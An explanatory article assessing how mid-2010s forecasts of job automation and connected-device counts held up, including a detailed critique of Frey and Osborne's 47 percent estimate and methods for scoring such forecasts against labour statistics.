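# How well did mid-2010s forecasts of automation and connected devices hold up?

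## The forecasts of 2013 to 2018 and what they claimed

Between 2013 and 2018, academics, international organisations, consultancies and technology analysts published forecasts of how many jobs machines would take over and how many everyday objects would go online. The most quoted came from two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, who put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation. Later estimates ranged from 9 percent of jobs in rich countries to 800 million workers worldwide. Newspapers and policy reports repeated these numbers for years, often without the definitions behind them. Several of the target dates have now passed.

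The forecasts appeared at a time of visible progress in computing and a weak job market. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) retold that story and added other examples of progress. Software could now decipher scrawled handwriting, which economists had considered outside the routine work of computers a decade before. Apple's Siri responded to spoken requests. Cheap sensors let machines monitor aircraft engines, water pipes and patients in intensive care. Robot prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, and a general-purpose robot named Baxter, which a worker could train by guiding its arms, cost 22,000 dollars.

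Unemployment had stayed high after the 2008 financial crisis, and some economists suspected that machines were part of the reason. Frey and Osborne cited a McKinsey survey in which 44 percent of the firms that had cut staff since the crisis had done so through automation. The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), an account from the researchers' own institution, describes a debate in 2013 that was already intense but in which nobody had yet quantified the future risk.

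Forecasters used five methods. An occupation-level estimate, such as Frey and Osborne's, gives each occupation one score, so every cashier in the country counts as equally automatable. A task-level estimate starts from the tasks each person does at work, which can differ between two people with the same job title. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used this second method to reach their 9 percent estimate in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

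Some forecasts came from surveys of people in a position to know. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would match people at particular tasks and jobs. For *The Future of Jobs Report* (January 2016), the World Economic Forum asked 371 employers, many of them very large, how their workforces would change by 2020.

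Vendor and analyst projections are market forecasts from companies that sell a product, or from firms that sell research to such companies. Most of the device forecasts are of this kind. *Internet of Things Adoption Base Expands* (Eddy, 2013) reported that the research firm Gartner expected 26 billion connected objects to be in use in 2020. Gartner (2017) expected 20.4 billion for the same year. Official projections come from government statisticians. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by occupation ten years ahead. Frey and Osborne describe its projections for 2010 to 2020 as extending historical staffing patterns and assuming normal technological progress, with no breakthroughs.

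### From a capable machine to a lost job

Several steps lie between a machine being able to do a piece of work and a change in the number of people employed. *Technical feasibility* means that existing or expected technology could do the work, regardless of cost or whether anyone adopts it. *Adoption* is the actual use of the technology by firms or households. *Displacement* is the loss of jobs because machines take over the work, not counting any jobs gained. *Net employment change* is jobs gained minus jobs lost from all causes, not only automation. Many studies also use the word *exposure* for the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or assist with. Like feasibility, exposure does not imply that anyone loses a job.

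An invented example shows how exposure, adoption, displacement and net employment change can differ within one supermarket. The shop employs ten cashiers. A self-service till can do seven of the ten tasks in a cashier's job, including scanning and taking card payments, but it cannot check a customer's age or correct a wrong price. The cashiers' exposure is therefore 70 percent, whether or not any shop has bought the till. The owner then decides that the machines cost less than the wages they would save and converts half the lanes, so adoption is 50 percent. The shop now needs seven cashiers instead of ten, so displacement is three jobs. In the same year, the owner hires four people to pack online orders and closes the butcher's counter because it has too few customers, which eliminates two more jobs. The shop has added four jobs and lost five, so net employment change is a loss of one.

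Arntz and colleagues explain that adoption lags feasibility because machines cost money, laws are unsettled and skilled staff are scarce. In a 2015 survey of German firms, 18 percent knew of "Industrie 4.0", the government's project for networked factories, and 4 percent had started such a project or were about to. Liability for driverless car crashes was still unsettled, and the Boston Consulting Group expected these cars to reach only a 10 percent share of vehicles by 2035. Adoption also slows if displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and pay falls, because a machine then has to be even cheaper to be worth buying.

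Adoption need not lead to displacement either, because workers can change tasks. Arntz and colleagues cite research showing that most of the adjustment to earlier computerisation happened within occupations, as workers moved their hours from routine tasks to tasks that complemented the machines. Employment can also rise despite displacement, because people are needed to build the new equipment, lower costs can bring a firm more customers, and workers who earn more spend more. One study they cite attributes a net gain of 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010 to computerisation. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, weighs the displacement effect against this productivity effect and treats the balance as an empirical question, since either could be larger in theory.

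### Which step each number describes

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure concerns the first step in the chain, whether computer-controlled equipment could do a job. They looked only at jobs that existed in 2010 and did not try to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) later wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and that it estimated how exposed existing jobs were without giving a timetable. That is somewhat generous to the original, which gave readers some reason to take 47 percent as a dated forecast. The 2013 text described the high-risk occupations as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" and offered the probability scale as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring occupations automated relatively soon.

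Frey and Osborne's wording can easily shift, as it does for cashiers. In one passage they write that self-service technology has largely substituted for the work of cashiers; in another they list cashiers among the occupations at high risk in future. The two statements are consistent if the first is about what self-service tills can do, not how many cashiers still have jobs.

The 9 percent estimate by Arntz and colleagues is also a feasibility figure, as is the 14 percent that Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini estimated for 32 countries in a 2018 OECD working paper. The 47, 14 and 9 percent estimates therefore differ on how much of people's work machines could do, and all three are compatible with almost any number of actual job losses. Summaries immediately blurred this distinction. *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (IZA World of Labor,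 2018) describes the 14 percent estimate, but its title refers to lost jobs.

For whole occupations, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Their respondents gave a 50% chance of this for truck driving by about 2027. Such a machine would be economically attractive as well as technically possible, but the question didn't cover whether anyone would buy it.

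The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) that about half of the world's work activities could be automated with technology that had already been demonstrated, but that fewer than 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of such activities. According to Wolters, the researchers forecast displacement by estimating how long a product would take to develop, when its cost would fall below the local wage, and how fast firms would then buy it, based on the past spread of products such as airbags, colour televisions and dishwashers. They projected that automation would displace between 10 million and 800 million full-time jobs by 2030, with a midpoint of 400 million. In the midpoint and fastest scenarios, between 75 million and 375 million people would have to switch occupational categories.

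The institute also expected rising incomes, ageing populations, investment and similar trends to create demand for 555 million to 890 million jobs. Even the low figure leaves a surplus of 155 million jobs with midpoint displacement, but it leaves a shortfall of 245 million with the fastest displacement. This subtraction is crude, because faster automation would itself raise incomes, but it shows that the net change could be positive or negative, depending on the scenario. The institute stated that "the intent of this research is not to forecast". Wolters quotes a headline of the time according to which robots might steal as many as 800 million jobs within 13 years.

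The World Economic Forum forecast the change in employment directly. Its 2016 report predicted that 15 economies with some 1.86 billion workers would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million over 2015 to 2020, a net loss of 5.1 million, or about 0.3 percent of the workforce. Machines were only one of the causes. The employers surveyed rated geopolitical volatility as the biggest threat to jobs and expected the most new jobs to come from young populations and growing middle classes in emerging markets.

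Less than three years later, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) forecast a net gain in jobs instead of a net loss. It projected that machines would displace 75 million jobs by 2022 while 133 million new roles emerged, a net gain of 58 million. The companies surveyed reported a decline of 0.98 million jobs and a gain of 1.74 million. The Forum scaled both figures up roughly 76 times to cover large firms worldwide, and advised treating the result with caution. The accompanying press release, the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), led with the forecast that machines would perform more than half of workplace tasks by 2025, up from 29 percent in 2018.

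| Year | Publisher | Headline number | Target date | Step it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Frey and Osborne | 47% of US employment at high risk | "perhaps a decade or two" | Technical feasibility |
| 2013 | Gartner, reported by Eddy | 26 billion connected objects in use | 2020 | Adoption |
| 2016 | World Economic Forum | Net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies | 2020 | Net employment change |
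| 2016 | Arntz and colleagues | 9% of jobs automatable in 21 OECD countries | None | Technical feasibility |
| 2017 | Gartner | 20.4 billion connected objects in use | 2020 | Adoption |
| 2017 | Grace and colleagues | Even odds that AI can drive a truck as well as a person | 2027 | Technical feasibility |
| 2017 | McKinsey Global Institute | About half of work activities automatable | None (technology of the day) | Technical feasibility |
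| 2017 | McKinsey Global Institute | 400 million full-time jobs displaced (range 10 to 800 million) | 2030 | Displacement |
| 2018 | OECD, reported by IZA World of Labor | 14% of jobs highly automatable in 32 countries | None | Technical feasibility |
| 2018 | World Economic Forum | Machines perform over half of workplace tasks | 2025 | Adoption |
| 2018 | World Economic Forum | 75 million jobs displaced, 133 million created | 2022 | Displacement and net employment change |

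Press coverage obscured these differences. An article in The Conversation traced most headlines about massive job losses to Frey and Osborne's study, and noted that the two had claimed only that replacing the workers would become technologically feasible. Replacement would also require investment, government permission and people trained to install and maintain the machines.

### Why count devices as well

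The number of connected devices in use is a simpler quantity than the number of jobs lost to machines, because it measures adoption directly and doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Smart meters in use can be counted, but to work out how many jobs self-service tills have displaced, an economist must estimate how many cashiers shops would employ without them, which no statistical office can observe. When a device forecast misses, the error is therefore easier to trace to the forecaster's method, which makes device forecasts a useful comparison for forecasts about jobs.

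Gartner's forecasts of connected objects are particularly convenient to compare because the firm forecast the total for 2020 several times. In 2013 it predicted 26 billion, and by 2017 it had lowered this to 20.4 billion. In between, Gartner (2014) estimated that 3.0 billion objects were in use in 2013 and predicted 4.9 billion in 2015 and 25 billion in 2020. The 2020 figure included 13.2 billion consumer goods and 3.5 billion objects in the automotive sector, so a later reader can check these categories as well as the total.

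Forecasts of device counts are hard to compare because they covered different devices. Gartner's forecast of 26 billion excluded personal computers, tablets and smartphones, while the network-equipment maker Cisco included them in its forecast of 50 billion devices for 2020. The forecasts are also hard to check because no one takes a census of connected objects. The later totals are also estimates, and many come from the same kind of analyst firms that made the forecasts.

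## How to turn a headline number into a claim that can be scored

A forecast of connected devices has to define a device before anyone can check it, and a forecast about jobs leaves even more to pin down. Six steps turn either kind into a claim that later data can support or contradict:

1. Find the forecaster's original wording.
2. Decide whether it describes technical feasibility, adoption, displacement or net employment change.
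3. Fix the quantity, the population and the deadline.
4. Choose the outcome data.
5. Choose a baseline, a simple forecast that the expert's forecast should beat.
6. Compute the error.

The order guards against hindsight bias, because someone who already knows the outcome can easily choose the reading, data or baseline that produces the verdict they expected.

### Pinning down the claim

Even careful writers can change a forecast when they repeat it. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) article discusses 27 occupations often cited as examples of automation. It first describes Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as the share of US jobs at risk between 2010 and 2030, but later treats the figure as a prediction that US employment would shrink by 47 percent within two decades. The original study never made that second prediction, which an economist could refute with a single employment table.

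Each kind of claim needs different evidence. A feasibility claim needs a machine that does the work, for instance in a trial. An adoption claim needs a count of machines in use, and a claim about net employment change needs a count of jobs. Displacement is the hardest to check, because people can lose their jobs while total employment holds steady. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, point out that employers may replace workers who cannot adapt to a new technology with others who can. If a bank dismisses 20 clerks and hires 20 who know the software, its total employment does not change.

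Vague words cause trouble at the third step. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, an essay from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can check this without deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Job titles can also be vague. The BLS article notes that some estimates of truck-driving jobs at risk count the three million jobs in a broad category that includes sales drivers, while the narrower category of heavy truck drivers has 1.7 million. "Half of all truck-driving jobs" could therefore mean 1.5 million or 850,000. Even "by 2020" can mean the first or the last day of the year, and a quantity that grows 20 percent a year would be a fifth larger by the last day.

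When a forecast can reasonably be read in several ways, the scorer can try each reading. If they all lead to the same verdict, the forecast is precise enough to judge.

### Outcome data and their faults

The most detailed US source on occupations is an employer survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, which covers about 830 of them. According to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the agency contacts a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces in six batches over three years. For the May 2025 estimates, 66.2 percent responded. Pooling three years of answers makes the figures for small occupations more reliable but blurs sudden changes. Suppose an occupation shrinks overnight from 100,000 workers to 70,000. A year later, only two of the six batches reflect the fall, so a simple average still gives 90,000, and the full drop appears only after three years.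 BLS adjusts the older batches for changes in total employment, but it assumes that industries change their mix of occupations slowly. BLS states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not encourage using the survey for comparisons over time.

The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed and people who work for private households. BLS includes them in the separate figures it compiles for its ten-year projections, and mixing the two sources produces false trends. The BLS article gives 0.89 million maids and housekeeping cleaners in the employer survey for 2009 and 1.49 million in the projections data for 2018. Comparing those two figures would show growth of 68 percent, but within the projections data the number barely changed between 2008 and 2018.

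Labour force surveys reach the self-employed and the unemployed because interviewers question households instead of employers. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) reports that the response rate of the main American one, the Current Population Survey, fell from 90 percent in 2013 to below 70 percent in 2024. At that rate, it takes about two months of answers to measure unemployment as precisely as one month did before. People without work are also more likely to drop out of later interviews, which may make unemployment look lower than it is. The survey has no data for October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown.

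Unemployment-insurance records are far more complete, covering about 97 percent of US employment, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. BLS uses them once a year to correct its monthly count of jobs, and the corrections can be large. The agency first estimated that employers added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then moved the figure as low as 157,000 and as high as 236,000, and arrived at 148,000 in February 2025. A scorer should therefore use revised figures. The insurance records do not list occupations, however. To get around this, Frank and colleagues collected monthly counts of people on unemployment benefits from every state, broken down by last occupation, for 2010 to 2020. These counts can show job losses that do not appear in employment totals, but they miss people who find new work quickly and do not show whether machines caused the losses.

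Changes in occupational codes can make an occupation appear to grow or shrink when it hasn't. In January 2020, the number of physicians and surgeons in the Current Population Survey appeared to drop from between 1.1 and 1.2 million to about 630,000. In *CPS occupation code change in 2020*, a discussion on the user forum of the data archive IPUMS, members followed the same people from December to January and found that many of the missing doctors were now coded as physician assistants or medical technicians. BLS's *Corrections to Current Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020* explains that, along with new codes, the agency had introduced a check that reassigned people whose education did not fit their stated occupation, and that the check contained programming errors. BLS corrected the data that September.

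An occupation can also appear to grow because its definition has widened. In 2010, the official definition of market research analysts expanded to include people who create marketing campaigns without doing any research.

Changes to occupational codes affect broad groups less than detailed occupations. When Britain's Office for National Statistics switched codes in 2021, a fault put about half of the 412 detailed occupations at high risk of miscoding. But ONS (2022) estimated that, among people who had stayed in the same job, correcting the fault would change no broad group by more than 0.3 percent. Broad groups are still of little help with a forecast about cashiers, because they count cashiers together with other sales workers.

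*Methods of Projections Evaluation*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes two ways the agency has handled changes in occupation codes when checking its own projections. For the 2012 to 2022 projections, it kept only occupations whose codes matched one to one. For 2014 to 2024, it kept all occupations by merging some and splitting others according to past ratios, so some of the "actual" figures are partly estimates.

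### Choosing a baseline

A forecast can come close to the outcome without showing skill. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, down from 110,000 ten years ago, and an expert forecasts 80,000 ten years from now. The outcome is 90,000, so the expert is wrong by 10,000. Someone who assumed no change would have been wrong by the same amount, and someone who continued the trend would have been right.

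BLS compares its occupational projections with a baseline in which every occupation keeps its current share of all jobs. If total employment grew by 10 percent in the example, this baseline would give 110,000 jobs, and the expert would beat it easily. The same forecast ties with one baseline, loses to another and beats a third. For an occupation that was already shrinking, continuing the trend is the most informative comparison, because the forecaster could already see the trend.

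Elaborate forecasting methods do not always beat simple rules. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections were in most cases about as accurate as naïve extrapolation.

### Measuring the error

The crudest measure is a count of hits and misses. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites research by Fye and colleagues in which 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer-range ones. Such rates do not show whether the failed forecasts were slightly late or completely wrong.

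For a quantity such as devices in use, the ratio of forecast to outcome measures the size of the miss. If an analyst forecasts 30 million devices for 2020 and households own 20 million, the ratio is 1.5. The number of years late is also useful, because the same ratio can go with different delays. If the total grows 15 percent a year after 2020, it passes 30 million in 2023, three years late. At 5 percent a year, it takes more than eight years. A ratio is not meaningful when the forecast and outcome have opposite signs. If a forecaster expects a loss of 20,000 jobs and employment rises by 5,000, it makes more sense to report the gap of 25,000.

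Automation risk scores need another measure, because they rank occupations without giving a number of jobs. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. If the scores predict job losses, their correlation with later job growth should be clearly negative. Take four invented occupations:

| Occupation | Risk score | Later job growth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −20% |
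| B | 0.7 | +10% |
| C | 0.3 | −10% |
| D | 0.1 | +20% |

The correlation here is −0.6. Its square, R², is 0.36, so the scores account for 36 percent of the variation in growth. With only four occupations, a correlation this strong could easily be chance. Correlation also ignores the overall level of growth. If every occupation had grown by 30 percentage points more, none would have shrunk and the correlation would still be −0.6. An unweighted correlation gives a tiny occupation as much influence as a huge one, which matters because most occupations are small. The median US occupation had about 54,000 jobs in 2019, according to the BLS article, while there were 3.6 million cashiers.

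The Brier score is for forecasts that state a probability. It is the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The scorer then averages these scores over many forecasts, and lower is better.

Forecasters who exaggerate can expect a worse score under this rule because, as *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (2025) notes, only the true probabilities give the lowest expected score. For an event with a true chance of 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 90 percent can expect 0.25. Saying 50 percent every time also scores 0.25, and random guesses average 0.33, according to Mühlbacher and Scoblic of the forecasting platform Metaculus.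 They add that a score near 0.25 need not mean poor judgement, because a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right will score close to that on questions whose true odds are near even.

A single 50 percent forecast, such as the one Grace and colleagues reported for truck driving by 2027, gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so it is informative only as part of a group of forecasts. Frey and Osborne's probabilities concern whether automating a job is feasible, so a Brier score based on job losses would test the wrong claim.

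### Hard cases

A forecast whose deadline has not passed is *not yet due*, however unlikely it looks. This applies to the McKinsey Global Institute's displacement figures for 2030 and to Frey and Osborne's "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to 2033 at the latest if counted from publication. If a forecast has no stated or implied date, waiting can never prove it wrong, so the verdict is *cannot be scored*. The same verdict applies when nobody collected the necessary data, or when reasonable readings of the wording lead to different answers. An estimate of what existing technology could do needs no deadline, because engineers could in principle have tested it on the day it was published.

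Claims that jobs are "at risk" are compatible with any employment figure, because even if an occupation grows, the risk may not have materialised yet. A scorer can still check whether machines now do the tasks in question, and whether occupations with high risk scores grew more slowly than others. A weak correlation between risk scores and employment growth is a good reason not to use the scores to predict employment, but it does not refute the original claim about what machines could do.

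Deadlines between 2020 and 2022 fall in the pandemic, when restaurants and shops cut jobs for reasons unrelated to automation. For this reason, BLS did not evaluate its projections for 2010 to 2020. The disruption also affected the data for longer than it affected the economy, because the employer survey's estimates for May 2023 still used responses from November 2020. For these forecasts, it makes sense to look at 2019 and a year after the recovery, such as 2024, as well as the deadline year. If a predicted fall in employment appears only in 2020, the pandemic is a much more likely cause than automation.

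Some forecasts may change the outcome they describe. Suppose an institute warns that software will replace half of a country's bookkeepers. If students then avoid the profession, employment may fall for lack of recruits and the warning will look accurate. If bookkeepers retrain for work the software cannot do, few will lose their jobs and the warning will look wrong, even though it was useful. In both cases the scorer should judge the forecast as written and record the reaction separately, along with evidence for it, such as a drop in enrolment soon after publication. If no evidence were required, a forecaster could excuse any failed warning by claiming people had heeded it.

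## How the 47 percent estimate was made

Before 2013, economists' rule was that computers could take over routine tasks, which follow steps a programmer can write down, and people would keep the rest. Driverless cars and software that read handwriting did not fit that rule, so Frey and Osborne proposed a new one. Given enough data, engineers could automate almost any task unless it ran into one of three unsolved engineering problems, which they called bottlenecks. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, fitted a statistical model to those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations. They then added up the jobs in every occupation that scored above 0.7.

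### Seventy labels and nine ratings

The judgements drew on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department. For each of the 70 occupations, the group read the job description and task list in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data". They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) count 37 occupations that got a 1, including cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers and loan officers, and 33 that got a 0, including surgeons, lawyers, plumbers and childcare workers. They note that the original paper does not explain how the group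 combined its members' opinions.

To extend these judgements to other occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a measure of each bottleneck. They chose nine O\*NET ratings:

| Bottleneck | What machines found hard | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Telling which new ideas are any good | Originality, fine arts |
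| Social intelligence | Reading emotions and responding sensibly | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

Most of the ratings describe the level of ability a job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb needs a low level, packing oranges into crates at speed needs a medium level, and open-heart surgery needs a high level. O\*NET has 246 such job characteristics, and Coelli and Borland object that the paper gives no detailed reason for picking these nine. Complex problem-solving or writing could have represented creative intelligence equally well.

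The bottlenecks were themselves forecasts. Frey and Osborne expected that highly creative jobs would probably escape automation for decades, and that engineers would not fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two. In a 2023 reappraisal, they recalled rating journalists, software engineers and art directors as low risk. By then, language models could write essays and image generators could turn a sentence into a picture. Frey still expected the 2013 bottlenecks to hold "for the foreseeable future", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*.

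The physical bottleneck has held up better. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers even in highly controlled environments. The 2013 scores were 0.009 for registered nurses and 0.64 for general maintenance and repair workers, so the model was much closer on nurses.

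### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne used a model called a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that occupations with similar values on the nine ratings are probably alike in how automatable they are. Each occupation labelled 1 therefore raises the estimate for similar occupations, and each one labelled 0 lowers it. The model gives every occupation a hidden value *f*, which can be any positive or negative number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) converts it into a score between 0 and 1. An *f* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones gets a score near 0.5, because the labels provide no evidence either way.

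The Gaussian process is more flexible than a model that gives each rating a fixed weight, in which an extra point of originality always changes *f* by the same amount. For example, the Gaussian process allows dexterity to matter only in jobs that involve little negotiation.

To compare the two models, Frey and Osborne trained each on a random half of the labelled occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a random one labelled 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The Gaussian process reached 0.894 and the simpler model 0.827. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but not that the labels were right, because the predictions were checked only against the labels themselves.

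The final model, trained on all 70 labels, produced scores from 0.0028 for recreational therapists to 0.99 for telemarketers. Each score estimates the probability that an occupation is "truly computerisable". Frey and Osborne acknowledge that nobody can confirm that an occupation is computerisable until someone has automated it.

Because the model allows for mistaken labels, an occupation's score can contradict its label. Surveyors were labeled 1 but scored 0.38, while waiters were labeled 0 but scored 0.94. Osborne and Frey later presented the waiters' score as a success for the algorithm because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One chain shows that some restaurants can manage without waiters, but not that the whole occupation can be automated. And if the algorithm was right, the experts had mislabeled a job they picked because they felt sure of it, so they may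 have mislabeled others.

### Accountants and watch repairers

Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, mainly criticised the labels. Their main example was accountants and auditors, who were labelled 1 and scored 0.94. Their O\*NET task list includes interviewing workers, recommending changes to managers and checking whether employees understand the organisation's objectives. Coelli and Borland also argued that AI would not take over interpreting financial information. Language models have weakened that argument, but the labellers were supposed to judge the equipment of 2013, which could do none of these things reliably.

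Other experts were less sure about accountants. For *The Future of Employment Revisited*, Stephany and Lorenz (2021) surveyed 35 Austrian specialists in machine learning and industry in the winter of 2017–18. They asked whether technology would replace the typical tasks of an occupation "to a significant degree" within ten years, a much easier condition to meet than automating every task. Even so, only 63 percent of those who answered said yes for accountants, and 18 percent for waiters.

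The phrase about big data may also have led the experts to label more occupations as automatable. Coelli and Borland point out that it required the experts to assume that the data already existed, although collecting it is a large part of many jobs. An insurance claims adjuster, for instance, has to find out what happened before analysing it. Twelve of the 13 managerial, professional and technical occupations labelled 1 had average or above-average ratings for "getting information".

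In The Conversation, Coelli and Borland add that the labellers were experts in machine learning, not in the jobs they judged. They suspect such experts also overrate the effect of their own field, as surgeons have been found to overrate their treatments. Their suspicion is plausible, but they have no direct evidence for it from the Oxford workshop.

Their most technical objection is that jobs needing skilled hands should get low scores if handling objects is a bottleneck. But in Frey and Osborne's own results, manual dexterity averaged 22 in low-risk occupations, 34 in medium-risk ones and 36 in high-risk ones. Watch repairers and people who sew by hand both scored 0.99. Frey and Osborne took the medium-risk group's high dexterity as a sign that better robots would gradually automate work such as repairs. That does not explain why dexterity was just as high in the group they expected machines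 to replace soonest. Coelli and Borland found no clear relation between the 70 labels and any of the three dexterity and work-space ratings. Across nearly all 702 occupations, higher ratings went with higher scores.

Part of this pattern is consistent with the theory, because jobs that need skilled hands often need little originality or persuasion, so they can score high even if dexterity itself lowers the score. Coelli and Borland fitted a simpler model to the same labels to estimate the effect of each rating while holding the other eight constant. In that model, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces make a label of 1 less likely, as the theory requires. But finger dexterity makes it more likely, and so does negotiation, which is supposed to be a social bottleneck. Seventy occupations are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping ratings with much confidence.

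The harder problem is whether the model could let a single bottleneck keep a job's automation score low, as it should. A robot that cannot handle tiny parts cannot repair watches, however little persuasion the job requires. Coelli and Borland doubt that the model was flexible enough to reflect this.

### Why the scores cluster near 0 and 1

Most of the 702 scores are either high or low. Frey and Osborne read this as a forecast of "two waves of computerisation". In the first, machines would take over transport, office and factory work. Progress would then slow on a "technological plateau" until engineers overcame the remaining bottlenecks.

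Coelli and Borland think the humps are much more likely to be an artefact of the method. Frey and Osborne trained the model on a nearly even split of yes and no labels, with nothing in between, and this kind of model tends to turn such labels into scores near 0 and 1. Osborne and Frey had already argued in 2018, in a reply to other critics, that the humps reflect the model's confidence, and that its success in predicting labels it was not trained on supports that confidence.

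This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one model gives cashiers 0.95 and surgeons 0.05, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank cashiers above surgeons, so both get the same AUC, but only the first model puts cashiers at high risk. Frey and Osborne also reported a measure that depends on the size of the scores, and the Gaussian process beat the simpler model on that too. But both measures test agreement with the labels, and the group had labelled only the cases it found clear, so these results give little reason to be confident about the unclear ones.

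Stephany and Lorenz tested how much the choice of model matters. They linked their Austrian experts' answers to a survey of workers in Austria and Germany and fitted two models. One used yes-or-no labels, and only for occupations on which at least 75 percent of the experts agreed. The other used the share of experts who had said yes, which was 0.63 for accountants. The yes-or-no model produced a distribution of risk with two peaks and a large high-risk group. The model based on shares produced a single peak in the middle and few workers at high risk. The ranking of broad occupational groups barely changed between the two.

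Stephany and Lorenz conclude from this that the choice of model explains most of the gap between the 47 percent and later, much lower estimates, including those built from individual tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the model based on shares also used about twice as many workers. No one can repeat it with the published Oxford labels, which give only a single 0 or 1 for each occupation. Still, it is a good reason to trust Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations more than their estimate of the share of jobs at high risk.

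### Where to draw the line

Frey and Osborne called occupations that scored above 0.7 high risk, those below 0.3 low risk and the rest medium risk. Using employment figures for 2010, they found that 47 percent of jobs were in the high-risk group, 19 percent in the medium-risk group and 33 percent in the low-risk group.

This way of counting classes every job in an occupation as high risk if the occupation scores just above the cutoff, and none of them if it scores just below. Suppose ten occupations of equal size all score 0.75. Those scores imply that about seven or eight of them are automatable, but the headline figure counts all ten. If they all score 0.65, the scores imply six or seven, but the figure counts none.

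Coelli and Borland recalculated the share for a range of cut-offs. They left out the self-employed, so their figure at a cut-off of 0.7 is 48.2 percent instead of 47. The examples in the last column come from Frey and Osborne's list of scores.

| Cut-off | Share of jobs at high risk | Examples that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | Car mechanics (0.59), teacher assistants (0.56) |
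| 0.7 | 48.2% | Maids and housekeepers (0.69), janitors (0.66) |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | Heavy truck drivers (0.79), carpenters (0.72) |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | Construction labourers (0.88), security guards (0.84) |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | Waiters (0.94), retail salespeople (0.92) |

The same scores could therefore have produced a headline of "almost two-thirds" or "less than a third" with a different cut-off. Any cut-off is arbitrary, as Coelli and Borland point out. A cut-off of 0.7 is not unreasonable, but 0.6 would have been about as easy to defend and would have added more than 11 percentage points to the estimate.

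### What Frey and Osborne said they were estimating

Frey and Osborne write in the 2013 paper that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also left out cases in which a machine takes over some of a job's tasks and frees the worker for others, and they do not predict how many years engineers will need to overcome the bottlenecks.

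Other passages in the same paper are much bolder. In the introduction, Frey and Osborne say they will argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". In the results, they write that most transport and logistics workers and the bulk of office support staff "are likely to be substituted by computer capital". They also write that employment in production occupations is "likely to diminish over the next decades", which is a forecast of jobs rather than of what machines can do. The text does not always match the scores. Frey and Osborne write that even software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", yet applications software developers score 0.042.

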